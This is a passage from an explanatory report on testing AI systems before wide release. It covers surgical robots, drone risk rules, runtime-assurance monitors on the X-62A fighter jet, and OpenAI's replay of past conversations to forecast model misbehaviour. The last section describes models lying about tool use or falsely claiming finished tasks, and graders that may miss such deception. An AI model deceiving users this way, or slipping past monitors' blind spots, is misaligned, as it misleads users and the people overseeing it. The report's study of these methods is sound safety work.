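| 4: Long-term study | Look for late or rare harm | Patients in routine care |

Yee's work on rabbits and the Johns Hopkins work on gallbladders both belong to stage 0. *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery*, by Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, reviewed research published between 2010 and May 2022 and found 129 studies of AI for use during robotic operations. All of them were also at stage 0, and none involved patients. Of the 129, 116 were done on a computer or on artificial materials, nine on dead tissue and four in live pigs.

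*The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez and Khan, 2024), written by the framework's supporters, adapts it to robots. For robots with AI, it recommends testing the AI on its own, then in simulators, and only then in a first patient. This order is better suited to a program that recognises anatomy than to one that moves instruments, because the Seoul program's faults appeared when its parts worked together.

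A large training set does not move a program to a later stage. *From scanner to scalpel* points out that an algorithm may learn from millions of past cases and still have no evidence from live use. Between the two, it includes a step called silent evaluation, in which the program runs during real care but its output affects nothing. For a surgical robot, this would mean comparing the movements it proposes with those the surgeon makes. This puts no patient at risk, but it is the same open-loop comparison that ranked the Seoul designs in nearly the wrong order. It could therefore reveal that a program misreads human anatomy, but it could not show that the program is safe to use on patients.

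Companies often sell robots before the later stages are complete. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found in 2023 that most robots had reached only stages 0 to 2b. Intuitive, which makes the market-leading da Vinci robot, was the only company with a full set of evidence, after more than twenty years.

### When to stop

A trial also needs rules for ending it early, and investigators write them before the first operation so that nobody can explain away bad results. Suppose a team plans ten operations and agrees to stop if two patients suffer a serious injury. If the robot's true rate of serious injury is 30%, the rule has an 85% chance of stopping the trial. If the rate is 5%, the chance is 9%. But a robot with a 15% rate, which would be unacceptable for most operations, would get through all ten more often than not, so the rule can't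 do much about a moderately dangerous robot. Stopping after a single serious injury would be stricter, but it would also end 40% of trials of the robot with the 5% rate.

Rules can also apply during an operation or after a device goes on sale. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from an American society of surgeons, proposes automatic shutdown triggers for any system that can begin an irreversible action by itself. It would also require several phases of trials and a registry of every patient. It does not set the minimum number of procedures or the number of hours allowed for reporting a critical incident, writing "X" for both.

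Stopping a surgical robot is not always safe. In the fourth rabbit, the monitor, a simple form of runtime assurance, stopped the arm before it had touched anything. A stop a few seconds later could have left the jaws clamped on half-cut tissue. The team therefore has to plan who takes over after a stop and how quickly, and rehearse the handover.

### Clearance by similarity to an older device

To sell a robot in the United States, a company usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market, mostly through tests that involve no patients. This procedure is called 510(k). If no such device exists, the company can use the De Novo route, as MIRA's did, in which the FDA assesses the risk of a new kind of device. The FDA reserves its most demanding review, premarket approval, for high-risk devices.

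Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, examined the 49 surgical robots that they found in the agency's records from 2015 to 2023. Forty-four had come through 510(k) and five through De Novo. Only 19 had clinical data to go with them. They also graded each robot's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical data |
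|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out a pre-programmed task | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Draws up a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Works with little or no supervision | 0 | 0 |

Comparing a new robot with an older device is defensible when the robot is a remote-controlled tool, because the surgeon supplies the judgement. It is a poor test of a learned program, because two robots with similar specifications can behave quite differently. The designs in the Seoul simulator all used the same arms and instruments, but their violation rates ranged from 6% to 94% depending on the software and its settings.

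Lee and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device differs only slightly from the one before, but the latest may eventually have little in common with the one that regulators originally examined. A De Novo device can serve as the starting point for later 510(k) applications, so the first learned robot cleared to cut tissue could make clearance easier for similar robots that follow. Some experts expect the FDA to require premarket approval for levels 4 and 5 instead.

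Software updates raise the same difficulty for surgical robots as for cars. The FDA lets a company submit a change control plan, which lists the planned software changes and the tests each must pass. After the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This is sensible only if the tests are good. If the Seoul team had used a plan that relied on error on recorded data, retraining a third layer would have counted as an improvement, although it tripled the rate of simulated violations. The IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) goes further and calls for continuous evaluation of robots that contain AI.

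### Where human use stands

Some machines already operate on patients without a surgeon guiding each movement. Examples in *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) include lasers that reshape the cornea, robots that mill bone for a new joint, and systems that aim radiation at a brain tumour. In each case the surgeon approves a plan, and the machine carries it out under supervision. Gumbs and colleagues put bone milling at level 4 autonomy, whereas Lee and colleagues put it at level 3, so the level alone is a weak guide to what a machine may do.

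These machines follow a programmed sequence. A surgeon can inspect the plan before the cutting starts, and bone keeps its shape while the robot works. A learned program like the one in Seoul generates its movements during the operation, in soft tissue that shifts when touched, so the surgeon has no complete path to approve beforehand.

Learned software has reached patients in less dangerous roles. Guzman and colleagues mention Moon Surgical's Maestro, a cleared robot whose AI helps control the camera during keyhole surgery. A badly aimed camera is a nuisance that the surgeon can correct. Horizon Surgical's robot for cataract operations comes closer to the tissue, because its AI identifies the structures of the eye and helps guide the arms. According to ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, the robot has been through a first trial in humans.

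No published trial has let a learned program cut a patient's soft tissue on its own. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in humans. The examples of autonomous surgery in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, published in May 2026, are all operations on pigs or pig tissue. General-purpose robots are no further along. The humanoid robots that UC San Diego announced in July 2026 had operated on live animals, but surgeons controlled them remotely throughout.

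## Small drones: testing first where few people are below

A delivery drone can fall on anyone beneath its route, but its operator can choose the route. If the first flights cross farmland, testers can see how the real aircraft fails in real weather, and probably nobody will be hurt. Testers have less choice about who is at risk with a surgical robot, which endangers the patient it operates on, or a driverless car, which has to cope with other road users.

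European authorities use this idea in the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which covers flights that are too risky for the simple rules on hobby drones but don't need the full certification of a passenger aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, published the current version, *SORA Main Body 2.5*, in 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in September 2025 but left the previous version in force (*ED Decision 2025/018/R*).

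### From the people below to the evidence required

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets a target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For collisions with crewed aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million hours where pilots mostly avoid other aircraft by sight, and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. These figures are meant to make drones no more dangerous than crewed aviation to people not involved in the flight.

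The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density below. A drone up to 1 metre across that flies no faster than 25 metres per second is in class 2 over fewer than 5 people per square kilometre, class 4 over fewer than 500 and class 5 over fewer than 5,000. Each increase of one class represents roughly ten times the risk. The operator can lower the class by taking precautions, such as flying where most people are indoors, posting observers on the ground or fitting a parachute.

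Air risk has four classes, from *a*, for airspace that crewed aircraft hardly ever use, to *d*, for the busiest. The ground and air risk classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), which runs from I to VI. A drone in ground class 4 needs level III in quiet airspace but level VI in the busiest.

The level determines how strong the evidence must be for 17 safety objectives, which include maintenance, crew training and flying in bad weather. Up to level III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement that the design complies. EASA verifies the design at level IV, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, as for a crewed aircraft. The operator then assembles the evidence into a safety case.

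### The arithmetic of a falling drone

A simplified example shows why the people below matter so much. Suppose a falling drone endangers 8 square metres and kills everyone it hits. Over 500 people per square kilometre, the average number of deaths per loss of control is

500 × 8 / 1,000,000 = 0.004

To stay within one death per million flight hours, the drone may lose control at most

0.000001 / 0.004 = 0.00025 times per hour

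Showing this with 95% confidence takes 12,000 hours without a loss of control (3/0.00025, by the rule of three). Above an area with 5 people per square kilometre, 120 hours are enough. The table compares these results with the minimum test hours in the European and British guidance for a drone up to 1 metre across, flown in quiet airspace with no extra precautions.

| People per km² | Average deaths per loss of control | Failure-free hours in the example | SORA level | Minimum failure-free hours in the guidance |
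|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00004 | 120 | II | 300 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 12,000 | III | 3,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 120,000 | IV | 30,000 (Britain only) |

The figure of 8 square metres is slightly cautious. EASA's *Guidelines for the Assessment of the Critical Area of an Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) model a person as a cylinder 1.8 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, and assume that the drone glides down at 35 degrees. It could then hit someone standing anywhere along the last 2.6 metres of its path (1.8/tan 35°). For a drone 1 metre across, that strip is 1.6 metres wide, the drone's width plus the person's. Adding a half circle at the end brings the area to 5.1 square metres. EASA's table of standard values uses 6.5 square metres, which would reduce the 12,000 hours to 9,750.

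The example also assumes that people are spread evenly, that nobody is indoors and that every loss of control ends in a fall onto a random spot. In practice, some drones that lose control land in empty fields, so the true number of deaths may be much lower. It could also be higher, because population maps based on where people live can show a shopping centre or a beach as empty. EASA therefore lets authorities require corrections to the maps.

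SORA sets 3,000 hours for level III, a quarter of the example's 12,000, partly because its density classes are coarse. A record of 3,000 hours without a loss of control supports a rate of one loss per 1,000 hours. That rate meets the target over about 125 people per square kilometre, but the same class extends to 500, where a drone compatible with the record could have four times the example's target death rate. SORA partly compensates by using the most crowded segment of the route and by requiring evidence other than flight hours.

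### Moving on to more crowded places

Operators can use their flight record to get permission to fly over more densely populated areas. In an example from EASA, a company starts at level II, over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, it may be allowed to fly at level III, over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Everything else must stay the same, and tests or analysis must show that the operator has dealt with any new hazards in the new areas.

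Much of the protection comes from where the drones are flown. A drone that lost control once every 100 hours would do so about 30 times in 3,000 hours. On the example's assumptions, those 30 failures would kill 0.12 people on average in an area with 500 people per square kilometre, but 0.0012 in an area with 5. The testers would learn the same thing about a failing motor in either place. Loss of control is an unusually good proxy for death because it precedes the harm and the testers can count it.

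EASA does not consider this method feasible from level IV upwards, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E* allows it at level IV with 30,000 failure-free hours. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year to complete them. After any loss of control, the manufacturer must find the cause, and if it changes the design, it must analyse whether the earlier hours still count. The authority also warns that flight hours do not allow an accurate analysis of some systems, including software, which need other checks. This seriously limits the method for a drone that relies on software to choose its path.

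Testers can also cause failures on purpose, for example by flying to the edge of radio range or disabling a component. These induced-failure tests exercise backup systems that might not otherwise switch on even once in 3,000 hours.

### Dummies, cadavers and parachutes

Testers can measure how badly a drone would injure people instead of assuming that everyone it hits dies. In 2017 ASSURE, a group of universities that does research for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published tests in which it dropped a 1.2-kilogram DJI Phantom 3 onto a crash-test dummy's head at about 15 metres per second, and blocks of wood and steel of equal weight at slightly higher speeds. According to injury formulas from car safety, the drone had at most a 0.03% chance of causing a serious head injury, while the blocks had at least a 99% chance. The drone's plastic body bends and absorbs part of the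 blow, so weight and speed alone are a poor guide to how badly an object will hurt someone.

The dummy is a proxy for a person, and its sensors and formulas were designed for car crashes, in which the head usually slows down over a longer time. Researchers at Ohio State University checked them by launching drones at the heads of human cadavers at up to 22 metres per second. One of 35 impacts fractured the skull, and the car-safety formulas predicted more injuries than occurred. This suggests the dummy tests overestimate the risk of head injury. But 35 impacts is a small sample, and neither kind of test measures the damage a spinning blade could do to a child's eye.

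Parachute tests are easier to interpret, because the parachute either opens in time or does not. The manufacturer ParaZero qualified a system under the American standard with 45 deployments covering five kinds of failure. If all 45 succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 6.4%. SORA lets operators lower the ground risk class by one or two for equipment that softens the impact, which corresponds to removing about 90% or 99% of the risk. Forty-five successes are compatible with a 90% reduction, but showing that fewer than 1% of deployments fail would take about 300 successes. Even then, a drone under a parachute could injure people, and a parachute may not have time to open just after take-off.

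### Avoiding other aircraft

To test collision avoidance without letting a drone hit an aeroplane, testers stage encounters in which a pilot flies towards the drone at a safely different height. They check whether the drone detects the aircraft and turns away in time. The flight paths are real, but each encounter takes an aircraft, a crew and a lot of planning, so testers cannot try every angle and speed.

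The rest of the evidence comes from simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings of American air traffic to build encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft turn, climb and change speed. A computer can use these models to generate millions of plausible encounters. Engineers simulate each one with and without the avoidance system and count near mid-air collisions, usually defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the count with the system divided by the count without it. SORA's annex on avoidance accepts a ratio of up to 0.66 in air class *b*, 0.33 in *c* and 0.1 in *d*.

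A ratio alone does not show how often collisions will happen. With a ratio of 0.33, a drone meets the target of one collision per 10 million hours only if it would have had no more than three in that time without the system. That number depends on local traffic, which may change, for example when helicopters arrive to fight a fire. The encounter model also has to include the aircraft that fly where small drones do. Radar tracks airliners well but often misses gliders and crop-dusters near the ground.

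Human observers are an alternative. EASA assumes that they cannot detect aircraft more than about 3.7 kilometres away, and says a warning should reach the remote pilot in less than 15 seconds. An aeroplane approaching at 100 knots covers 3.7 kilometres in 72 seconds, so a warning that took 15 seconds would leave the pilot 57 seconds to move the drone out of the way.

### The American rule for flight beyond the pilot's sight

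American delivery companies already fly drones beyond their pilots' sight, but they need individual approvals and exemptions. The FAA proposed a general framework, Part 108, on 7 August 2025. The final version is legally due by 7 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it had been under White House review since 10 July and was still unpublished on 3 December.

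The main dispute is over who must give way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to yield to drones. They would not have to yield when arriving at or leaving airports, in certain controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Drones would then not need to detect the aircraft that are hardest to detect. But pilots would have to spot an object perhaps a metre across in time to avoid it, which would be difficult. The FAA reopened comments on this issue in January 2026. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

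On 27 August the FAA announced a second phase of its BEYOND programme of drone trials, with up to eight new participants (AirPro News, *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 To Expand Drone Integration*, 2026). The new phase will examine flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders (Daleo, *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration*, 2026). The air risk there is higher or the rules are more complicated, so the programme is another case of gradual exposure.

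### What delivery fleets have shown

Zipline, which began by carrying blood to hospitals in Rwanda, has the longest record. The company says that by 2025 its drones had flown more than 100 million miles without a serious injury. At about 60 miles per hour, that is about 1.7 million flight hours. By the rule of three, this excludes only death rates above about 1.8 per million hours, so even this record was not quite long enough to show, from deaths alone, that the drones met SORA's target. Many of those miles were also flown over thinly populated country. A count of losses of control would be more informative, but delivery companies publicise miles and deliveries more readily.

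Amazon's crashes show both the value and the limits of testing over empty ground. In December 2024, two of its MK30 drones fell within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Investigators' records show that, after a software update, faulty readings from the laser sensors caused the software to register that the drones had landed, so it cut power to the propellers in mid-air. The previous model had physical switches that confirmed a landing. Nobody was hurt, and Amazon suspended deliveries while it corrected the software. Over a suburb, the same update could have brought down several drones above people, even if the fleet had flown safely before.

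In October 2025 two more MK30s struck the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one shortly after the other. A crane can go up in a day, and hours flown over farmland are no evidence that a drone will avoid one. In its guidance, EASA tells operators to look for this kind of new hazard before they move to a more crowded area.

### Harm that weight, speed and place do not limit

SORA works because the harm a falling drone can do is physically limited by its weight, its speed and the number of people it can reach. The first two limits are robust. SORA uses the highest speed the drone can be commanded to fly instead of the planned speed, because a loss of control may remove a lower limit set in software.

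The third limit depends on the drone staying inside its permitted volume. Operators must leave a buffer around the flight area and assess the land beyond it, out to at least 5 kilometres. The chance of the drone leaving the permitted volume must be below one in 1,000 per flight hour, or one in 10,000 where the surroundings require the strictest containment. A separate system that ends the flight when the drone crosses the boundary can help operators meet this requirement, and is a form of runtime assurance. For the land beyond the buffer, EASA uses the average population density because it assumes that a drone out of control flies off in a random direction. That average does not reflect the risk if a hijacker steers the drone towards a football crowd.

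SORA excludes security partly for this reason, and EASA tells operators to assess damage to critical infrastructure separately. Such damage can happen even without an attacker. In September 2022 a delivery drone from Wing, a sister company of Google, came down on power lines in a suburb of Brisbane and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers. The area of impact was a few square metres, but the harm spread through the power network. Dangerous cargo also makes the calculation unreliable, so SORA excludes explosives and hazardous medical samples.

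Tests of a drone that can only fall or stray can therefore begin over empty land with little danger to anyone. A general agent that works through a computer has no equivalent of the 8 square metres, because a single command can affect machines and people anywhere the network reaches.

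## The X-62A: a fighter jet flown by a learned program

A dogfight, in which two fighter jets manoeuvre at close range for a shot, endangers both crews even over empty desert. The US Air Force wants uncrewed combat aircraft to fly alongside its pilots, so it needed to know how a learned program behaves in such a fight. It tested learned programs in the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, with people aboard who could take over. The Air Force Test Pilot School flies the X-62A from Edwards Air Force Base in California. The programs came from Air Combat Evolution, a project that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2019.

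### From simulated to real dogfights

The programs learned by trial and error in simulated fights. In August 2020 DARPA ended an eight-team contest with a simulator match between an experienced F-16 pilot and the winning program, built by the small company Heron Systems. The program won 5–0, mostly with very accurate head-on gun attacks. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) recounts the match and acknowledges that the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no real sensor provides.

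Pilots are also not allowed to use the winning tactic in training. They normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not attack each other head-on, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The programs had also not been trained to avoid breaking the jet, Defense News (2024) reported. The 5–0 result was therefore good evidence that a program could outfight a person in that simulator, but no evidence that the program was safe to fly.

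DARPA had planned to try the programs on small drones next, but it went straight to the X-62A. Skipping the drones saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). It also replaced an uncrewed test with one that put a crew at risk, so the decision made sense only if the protection on the X-62A was very good.

*Autonomy for the World* describes the checks that Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied programs, carried out before flight. A program had to win more than 90% of the fights it began with an advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. Engineers then ran it on real aircraft hardware before it flew.

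In December 2022 the programs flew the X-62A for the first time, against simulated opponents. As with the Lincoln on the Michigan track, the vehicle was real but had nothing to hit. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against the crewed F-16 for two weeks, first defensively, then on the attack, and finally in nose-to-nose passes. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

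### What the flights showed

Kohler counts 21 test flights, during which the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), engineers sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day and sometimes loaded a new version while the jet was in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but Defense News includes the dogfights in the total.

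The safety pilots never had to take over in 21 flights. By the calculation used for the eight gallbladders, that record is compatible with a program that needs a takeover in up to 13% of flights. The calculation also assumes that the program stayed the same, but it changed constantly. The lack of takeovers is also little evidence of how often the automatic protection stepped in, which could disengage the program by itself. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force gave that number when they announced the results.

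Flight revealed faults that simulation had missed. DARPA reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. Shield AI says, for example, that its program closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, which made the engagements hard to manage. The pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to the distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved at the next test. Counting simulated wins could not have exposed the fault, because a reckless approach that ends in a kill still counts as a win.

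Officials would not say how often the X-62A won. Lieutenant Colonel Hefron, who managed the project for DARPA, told reporters that the project's purpose was to show that learned programs could be tested safely. That is a reasonable aim for a first trial, but without the results, outsiders cannot tell how well wins in simulation predict wins in real flight.

### How runtime assurance works

The crew could not have been the main protection. Shield AI says that the rules for breaking off a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. If the closing speed was 1,200 miles per hour, as seems likely, two jets flying straight at each other from 2,000 feet apart would reach the separation limit in about 0.6 seconds, barely enough time for a pilot to notice.

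The X-62A therefore has an automatic safety system that its engineers proved in the late 1990s and left unchanged for the AI tests. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental program, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says this made every test no riskier than ordinary flying in an F-16.

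Engineers call the general method runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a system already fitted to ordinary F-16s to stop them hitting the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

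When a learned program is flying, one common version of the method repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The program proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. A monitor calculates where the jet would be a moment later if it obeyed.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates a fixed backup manoeuvre and checks whether the jet would stay within its limits on altitude, separation and load.
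4. If it would, the command goes through. If not, the backup flies the jet.

The third step is necessary because a jet can be within every limit and still be certain to break one. Suppose a jet is descending at 600 feet per second towards a floor of 10,000 feet. The backup takes one second to roll the wings level, then slows the descent by 100 feet per second every second. With w for the rate of descent, t for the delay and a for the deceleration, the height lost is the same sum as a car's stopping distance:

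w·t + w²/(2a) = 600 + 1,800 = 2,400 feet

The backup must therefore take over by 12,400 feet. At 12,000 feet the jet is still well above the floor, but it is too late to stop it from dropping below.

If the jet starts in a state from which the backup works, it stays in such states, because the monitor passes only commands that lead to another one. This holds whatever the learned program proposes, so engineers can rewrite the program without verifying the monitor again. That made thousands of changes per flight tolerable on the X-62A. Using a monitor may also help with certification. In 2024 Colonel Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said that there was no way yet to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. But Hobbs and colleagues point to a published standard for runtime assurance on uncrewed aircraft, which would let a certifier concentrate on the simpler parts.

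### When it fails

Runtime assurance works only if engineers can define the dangerous states in advance, the sensors can detect them, and the backup can still recover the aircraft at that point. Low altitude meets these conditions well because the ground does not move, maps record its height, and pulling up nearly always helps.

Even then, the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If the diving jet carried more weight than the model assumed and slowed its descent by only 80 feet per second every second, it would need 2,850 feet to level off. A backup that took over at 12,400 feet would let it sink 450 feet below the floor. Engineers add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin makes the backup interrupt more often. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the ground-collision system off. Its designers therefore let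 it wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, and ranked preventing collisions below avoiding harm and interference. It does not act during landing or refuelling, or when a system it relies on has failed.

Keeping a safe distance from another aircraft is harder, because the monitor has to predict what the other pilot will do. If it allows for every turn the opponent's jet can make, it will constantly interrupt a dogfight. If it instead relies on the opponent to follow the training rules, as the F-16 pilots over Edwards had every reason to do, it protects the crew only while the opponent follows them.

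No backup manoeuvre can bring back a missile after launch, so a monitor would have to identify a wrong shot and stop it before it was fired. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that work on runtime assurance has focused on keeping the vehicle safe, for example from collisions, and tries to extend it to checking whether a command leaves the whole mission achievable. Extending it to the choice of target would be even harder.

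### From safety pilots to uncrewed aircraft

The Air Force has since given the programs harder tasks. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a program on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. The program had to find its targets with a real sensor, which removed one of the unrealistic advantages that programs had in 2020. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel series that month, in which the school tested new rules to keep a program within limits set by the user.

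DARPA (2026) announced in July that a program had also begun flying one of a group of standard F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. A pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. The aim is to test several aircraft together, since the X-62A is the only one of its kind.

Two uncrewed combat aircraft made their first flights in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026 the Air Force announced that it was integrating mission software from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI on the two designs. Shield AI had earlier tested its programs on the X-62A with a crew aboard.

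The X-62A's record does not transfer directly to these aircraft, because its last safeguard was a person taking the controls. An uncrewed jet needs a backup that can keep it flying indefinitely, since it cannot simply stop as a car can. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the backup return the jet to a safe circling path. Over a test range, circling gives a remote operator time to decide what to do next. In combat, a circling jet would be an easy target, and jamming might cut off the operator. Testers can reduce the danger of early flights by keeping them over sparsely populated land, as civil drone operators do, but this does not show whether the backup would be useful in war.

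### What US policy requires of testing

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which contains the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons, requires realistic testing of hardware and software. A weapon should work as intended against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must break off or request operator input. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

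If a system changes after operational testing, including by learning, the directive requires further tests to confirm that the safety features still work. The X-62A team's practice of changing software between flights suits an experiment but would be hard to reconcile with this rule in a weapon already in service. The directive sets no failure rate or minimum number of trials, so it leaves the hardest decision, how much evidence is enough, to the officials who review each weapon.

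### An enemy who adapts, and civilians

Critics of range testing doubt that any range can meet the directive's standard. The opponent over Edwards was a colleague who followed safety rules, and there were no civilians to mistake for a target. An Air Force test pilot made part of this objection in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), noting that the X-62A tests lacked real sensors, contested conditions and uncooperative adversaries. The infrared tests of 2026 have since addressed the lack of real sensors.

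Valpiani, by then a brigadier general and a programme manager at DARPA, acknowledged in July 2026 that many hard questions remained about how far anyone could trust combat AI in "the extreme fog and friction of modern warfare". He said DARPA's next programme would put the programs into more realistic scenarios to answer those questions. Shield AI also trains its programs in simulation against a league of opponents that keeps improving.

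This is a good reply for flying, since each stage since 2020 has removed some unrealistic assumption, but it is weaker for an enemy that adapts. A league of simulated opponents explores only the tactics and sensors in its simulator, while a real enemy can study the aircraft for months and secretly prepare a trick that works on every jet running the same program. Testers could imitate such an enemy more closely by hiring a separate team of pilots and electronic-warfare specialists to beat the program and letting them keep their methods secret until the flight.

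There is no comparable fix for the risk to civilians. A range can stage an airliner's flight path or radar signal, but it cannot reproduce the variety of people and vehicles near a real battle, and nobody may test the program's restraint by giving it live weapons among them. The monitor cannot make up for this, because it can compare an altitude with a limit, but no sensor measures whether the people in a truck are soldiers.

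## OpenAI's replay of past use to forecast a new model's behaviour

Unlike testers of fighter jets and surgical robots, companies that release language models usually have a record of what millions of people asked the previous version to do. OpenAI uses this record to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method Deployment Simulation.

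Most safety tests for language models cannot forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, because testers write hard or hostile prompts or collect prompts that made earlier models misbehave. A model that fails on a tenth of these prompts may fail in one in a thousand ordinary conversations, or one in a million.

### How the replay works

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
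2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A language model grades every reply against fixed descriptions of known misbehaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up three prices and add them. The new model answers the same request. If it claims to have checked a website it never opened, the grader records a case of lying about tools.

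The test is open-loop because the user never reacts to the new reply. Unlike the Seoul team's test on surgical recordings, however, it does not penalise a reply for differing from the old one. Williams and colleagues also simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Their graders judged only the final reply, so this result is weak evidence about harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as a user's growing dependence on the model.

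The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' software built on the models, so the forecasts do not cover some uses where a failure could cause serious harm.

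Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the grader also reads the reasoning the model writes before its reply, which may reveal that the model knew a statement was false.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also means that step 5 cannot reveal behaviour the grader fails to detect. If the grader misses some form of deception, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate.

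### How good the forecasts were

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but replaced them on 20 April with forecasts from an improved simulation. By then the model was in use, although nobody on the team had looked at the results. The team reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models after the fact.

For nine kinds of harmful content, Williams and colleagues could compare the replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Over three launches, 13 of the rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the usual test did so in 7. The replay was wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, predicting a fall when the real rate rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

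This lead is uncertain because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases. The replay was right in all five, which would happen by luck one time in 32. But three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the hard prompts, so those prompts could not predict the direction of change. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay got 8 right and the hard prompts got 9 right, which is little better than guessing.

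The replay also forecasts how often a behaviour will occur. Across 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 times.

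A high correlation between forecast and actual rates is easy to get, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the rates published for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88, but the previous model's rates correlate with them at about 0.87.

Overall, the replay did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on a measure chosen in advance was no better (P = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that the replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer, but an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on them, and nobody knows before release which categories they will affect.

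The table shows some of the better and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
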